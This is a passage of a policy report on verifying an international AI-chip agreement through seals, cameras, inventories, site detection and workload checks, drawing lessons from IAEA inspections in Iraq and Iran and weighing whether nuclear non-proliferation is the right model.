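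Inspectors can examine the broken device for tool marks and compare its log with readings from nearby devices. A real power cut should also appear in the records of the grid company and of other equipment on the same circuit. A recount is usually more informative than any of these checks because it shows whether all 72 chips are still in their slots and unaltered. If they are, it hardly matters who tore the seal, but missing chips would be a much more serious matter to investigate.

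Frequent false alarms do damage even when nobody makes an accusation. Inspectors who have checked 80 broken seals without finding anything may examine the next one less carefully, and an operator could break a few seals on purpose to encourage this. An inspecting rival state could also abuse alarms by using every fault as an excuse for another, closer look at a data hall. Both sides therefore have reason to keep the fault rate low and to limit what inspectors may see when they respond.

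Deciding who is responsible can be difficult even when everyone knows what happened. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

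Iran chose to remove IAEA cameras in 2022, whereas military strikes interrupted inspections in 2025. Iran's responsibility for the continuing gap in knowledge depends on whether inspectors could safely return. The four-government joint statement *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK Government, 2026) cites the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason keeps them out. Iran points to the threat of further attacks, and the strikes of February 2026 showed that the danger was real. But the IAEA told Iran that month that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. Iran has also withheld written reports on its damaged facilities, which it could supply without admitting inspectors.

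### Rules to settle beforehand

The collapse of the Cairo agreement suggests that procedures for restoring access are hard to negotiate after a break, when neither side trusts the other. An agreement on chips should include these procedures from the start.

At Natanz in April 2022, the new cameras were working before the old seals came off. Operators and inspectors could usefully follow the same order for any planned change of equipment. After an unplanned break, the rules for emergency openings could apply, and the operator would also stop moving chips in the affected area until inspectors had visited.

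How soon inspectors must visit could depend on the number of chips in doubt. It would take *n* unobserved chips 1,000/*n* years to perform 1,000 chip-years of computation. That is nearly 14 years for one rack, two months for 6,000 chips and 3.6 days for the whole example facility. Inspectors could therefore wait up to two months, the timeliness goal suggested earlier, if no more than 6,000 chips were in doubt, but would need to arrive sooner if there were more.

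An operator that missed the deadline could be required to switch off the affected racks. At an assumed $30,000 a chip and a five-year working life, the example facility's chips lose about $1.7 million in value each day, so the operator would have strong reason to admit inspectors quickly. A hostile inspectorate could exploit this rule by arriving late, so any delay by the inspectors would have to extend the deadline.

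An agreement would need separate provisions for war, when inspectors may be unable to travel and a state under attack may fear that their findings will help the attacker choose targets. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to the Associated Press. A data centre's layout could be just as sensitive. The parties could agree in advance to keep sending some evidence if visits stop, such as attestations and camera hashes that reveal nothing about the building. Either side could still cut that connection, but doing so would be a clear breach with a known date.

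A rule on consequences can fail because governments prefer not to apply it. The IAEA's Statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board made such a finding against Iran in June 2025, but repeatedly deferred the report to give Iran more time (UK Government, 2026). It reported Iran in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026). The 15 months between finding and report would be about a quarter of an AI chip's useful life.

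## What would these techniques fail to show?

Even with full access and an unbroken record, an inspectorate could say with some confidence only that the declared chips were still in place. An agreement on AI might also require it to know whether a country had undeclared chips and whether operators were using their chips only in permitted ways, and it would need other evidence for both.

Seals, cameras and counts show almost nothing except whether declared chips are still in place. Inspectors can sample only the chips on the operator's list and seal only the racks they know about. Inside a declared building, they might also notice an unlisted rack or see an extra tray arrive on camera. But they learn nothing about a building they don't know about, and very little about what any chip is computing.

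### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA knew only what its inspectors learned on twice-yearly visits to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The inspectors mainly visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. According to Baker, Iraq ran its secret weapons programme in buildings next to the declared ones.

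After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities. An April 1992 IAEA account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, says the list Iraq submitted on 27 April 1991 named 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. The list left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and the sites for developing weapons.

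The first inspection team arrived in May. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, but the inspectors soon found most of the material that had been under safeguards. Iraqi staff had moved irradiated, highly enriched fuel off the site at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. The record of declared material had therefore remained largely accurate despite the war.

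The secret programme came to light in other ways. Iraq had described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but inspectors noticed that its huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets didn't fit that use. Intelligence photographs then showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The objects were magnets for enriching uranium. On the second mission, two inspectors chased a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles and photographed the equipment on board.

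On 7 July, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment. Its new declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, about 40 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 10 tonnes. Some was imported and some was extracted during fertiliser production. Even perfect seals on every container at Tuwaitha would not have exposed any of this.

Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as other states that, like Iraq, built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, but found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility. The seals and counts may have deterred diversion, or secret facilities may have been easier. Either way, a state that wanted to cheat on a chip agreement would probably avoid the sealed racks too.

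### How safeguards changed afterwards

The gap was partly deliberate. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators of the original agreements expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. The negotiators also doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, knew of no good way for the IAEA to search for hidden sites, and thought states would refuse inspectors the access they needed.

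After 1991, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples and requiring design information earlier. It also negotiated a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state had to accept separately. States with this protocol report much more, including uranium mines, other buildings at nuclear sites, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. The IAEA still relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to decide where to look. It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

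By June 2026, 140 states had both agreements in force, according to a statement to the IAEA's board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026). The search for undeclared material still takes years. For 2024, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 61 states with an Additional Protocol had any undeclared material. It could draw no such conclusion about another 31 states, which had no protocol.

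Much of the Additional Protocol would transfer to chips. States could report factories that make server racks or cooling plates, as well as unmonitored buildings beside a monitored data hall. Environmental sampling would not transfer, because chips leave no residue. A day's notice before an inspection would also leave enough time to remove several racks by lorry.

### Where the world's chips are

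*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals this way and found that the proposals focused mostly on facilities already under monitoring.

Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier chips, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, which leaves about 17 million unlocated. Few of these are likely to be hidden on purpose. Epoch AI works from permits, company documents and satellite pictures, and has looked only for large sites. An inspectorate that could demand answers from owners would locate many more chips.

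More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI hasn't traced to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a group and about 3.36 million to other owners. It says these include dozens of smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects, companies that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill the example facility ten times.

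Knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is, because a company based in one country may build data centres in another. Epoch AI's totals come mostly from manufacturers' revenue. Manufacturers record that revenue when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be used until weeks or months later. Smuggled chips need a separate estimate because nobody reports those sales.

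### How small a hidden site could be

How hard it is to find an undeclared site depends on its size. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions, with computing power measured in H100s. One chip in the example facility has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

| Computing power | Chips like those in the example | Power needed | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000, or about 56 racks | About 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
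| 1,000 H100s | 400, or fewer than 6 racks | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 40, or 10 trays | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites can find the largest of these sites fairly reliably. A building of about 2,000 square metres with an array of cooling towers stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts.

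Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and a site that small resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. The power supply at Tarmiya was a useful clue because the plant was huge.

Even after a serious theft from the example facility, the stolen chips could be hidden in a site of this kind. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, an AI data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so 1,000 stolen chips would need about 2.4 megawatts, less than the largest site Clymer's classifier missed. Eight chips, enough to exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would need about 20 kilowatts and could run in the back room of a small business.

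Two other proposals in the survey would regulate sites that are hard to see from outside. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above about 100 H100s' worth of computing speed, while Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the threshold at about 1,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Inspectors can check each monitored chip however low the threshold is, although enforcement will cost more, and factories can keep registering every chip they make. But smaller hidden sites give off weaker signals and have more innocent buildings around them. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a violation needs, better chips fit more of that power into a small building, and new training methods let scattered sites work together over slower connections.

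The 10,000-H100 figure is only a rough guide. It rests on one openly published analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Informants don't rely on cooling towers to identify a site, although a small site employs fewer people who might talk. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if actively concealed, though hiding the largest would be difficult.

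### The opening inventory

An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring the chips it already had. Suppose the operator of the example facility owned 105,800 chips at that point, declared 100,800 and kept the other 5,000 in a building elsewhere. Later checks at the declared site would all succeed. They would correctly find that the books balanced each year, the seals were intact and every chip in the sample was in its slot, but they would miss the 5,000 chips outside the agreement.

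When nuclear inspectors first checked North Korea's opening declaration, they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed, according to Baker. Nuclear material can carry evidence of its past, so measuring what a state declares may point to something it has left out. A declared chip, however, gives no clue about how many others its owner bought.

Inspectors would have to compare the declaration with outside records, especially manufacturers' sales, import papers and electricity bills. Sales records would be the most useful, but they become less reliable each time someone resells a chip. An amnesty might also help. If owners could declare forgotten or smuggled chips without penalty for the first few months, those who had no plan to break the agreement would have little reason to stay silent.

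Tracking chips from the factory is much easier because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the fast memory, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each new chip through testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored facility, and would require any factory that refused tracking to stop production. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex.

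Tracking works only for chips made after it starts, because no register existed to record the serial numbers of earlier chips, such as those made in 2024. But if tracking works, inspectors need to solve the problem of hidden chips only once, at the start, because no new chips can be added to the hidden stock.

The hidden stock would also become less useful with age. Its owner could not openly buy spares or replacements, and after five years the chips would be several generations old. But old chips may remain dangerous if algorithms improve quickly enough that a violation needs much less computing power each year. Each year without a register also adds another year's production to the stock that inspectors would have to find, which is a good reason to start registering new chips before there is any treaty to enforce.

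### What the chips are computing

A rack can hold the same 72 chips behind an unbroken seal for a year while they train a model that the agreement prohibits. The operator sends instructions and data over the network, so nobody has to open a door to start the job. The physical record would look the same if the chips had spent the year on permitted work, such as weather forecasting.

Researchers have therefore proposed additional checks on use:

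- **Power.** Meters show when chips are working and how hard, which may help distinguish some kinds of work, but a permitted training run and a forbidden one could look much alike.
- **Network traffic.** Large training runs need many chips to exchange data constantly, so monitoring or limiting the connections between groups of chips can reveal or prevent some of them.
- **Re-run workloads.** The operator declares what each job did and keeps the inputs, and a trusted computer repeats a random selection to see whether the results match.

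Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) combine the last two methods in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose a device that would record a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later have a random selection checked against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, but each check means repeating the work, which is harder than reading a serial number because AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice.

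Such checks would still need physical custody, so seals and cameras would help inspectors verify how chips are used, even though they can't verify it themselves. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building so that all traffic has to pass through the device, and their design doesn't cover undeclared chips. If an operator could install a hidden cable, the hashes would no longer cover all the traffic. Re-running a declared job wouldn't reveal a job run on chips that inspectors don't know exist.

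### Chips that are supposed to be off

When an agreement requires chips to be switched off, custody checks can show most of what inspectors need to know about how the chips are used. Any computation is then a violation, so inspectors need to know only whether the chips have power, not what the software is doing.

A single running rack would also be much easier to detect from power readings if all 1,400 racks were meant to be off, because little besides the lights would be drawing power. In a working hall, one rack accounts for less than 0.1% of the roughly 121 megawatts that the example facility's chips give off at full load.

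To check that chips stay switched off, inspectors could combine a meter on the power supply with seals on the switches and racks. The meter should reveal a rack secretly powered from that supply, and the seals and counts should reveal chips taken elsewhere to run. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off as a fallback for when other checks can't give enough assurance. Gathering the chips in monitored buildings makes switching off practical because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Undeclared chips would remain as much of a problem, and this level of assurance is available only for chips that do no useful work.

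### Is nuclear non-proliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear comparison altogether because they think it encourages false hopes of controlling the spread of AI models and puts too much emphasis on weapons. Their article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), responds to AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have suggested the IAEA as a model.

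Their first premise is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, and anyone can download and modify many of the models. This is a good reason not to expect one agency to govern every use of AI. The difference matters less to an inspector counting trays, who does the same work whatever the trays are for. But it would make political support for inspections harder to win, since most of the chips' owners would be ordinary businesses with no interest in weapons.

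Horowitz and Kahn next argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, and a few companies dominate their production, but smugglers have still moved large numbers to China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, while better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. Trained models are software, which people can copy indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which fails once buyers can buy elsewhere.

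The smuggling evidence is real but limited. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are only about 2% of Epoch AI's world total, and smugglers moved them when no general register recorded where chips were. The rest of the argument is a stronger objection to export controls than to mutual inspection. If China and the United States both accepted inspectors, a new Chinese chip factory would be another site to monitor rather than a way around the system. The objection about better algorithms is harder to answer, because they create the same falling threshold that worries Koopmanschap and Barten. A seal on a rack also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model.

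Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even a crude one changes a state's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might create a sharp divide, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are right, no particular number of chips marks the point at which a state becomes dangerous, and any limit will be somewhat arbitrary.

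An arbitrary limit can still be verifiable. Together, the American and Soviet (later Russian) arms treaties limited missiles and warheads by the thousand, though each additional one added only incrementally to a side's strength. Baker notes that inspectors under the more extensive treaties used mostly simple methods, such as counting and measuring length. They visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence. These treaties may be a better nuclear precedent for chips than non-proliferation, since they let two rivals check each other's stocks without requiring either side to give them up.

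Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing institutions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on standards designed for AI. They warn that working on an "IAEA for AI" diverts effort from more practical work. That may well be true of a new world agency, but individual techniques can transfer without one. The IAEA's metal seal began as a tax authority's seal. A national regulator could seal stored chips, and an auditor could count the chips for an insurer or a lender, without any non-proliferation system.

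Inspectors would still need the right to enter a building to use these techniques there. The IAEA already had seals, cameras and trained inspectors when it missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but it could look further only where states allowed it.
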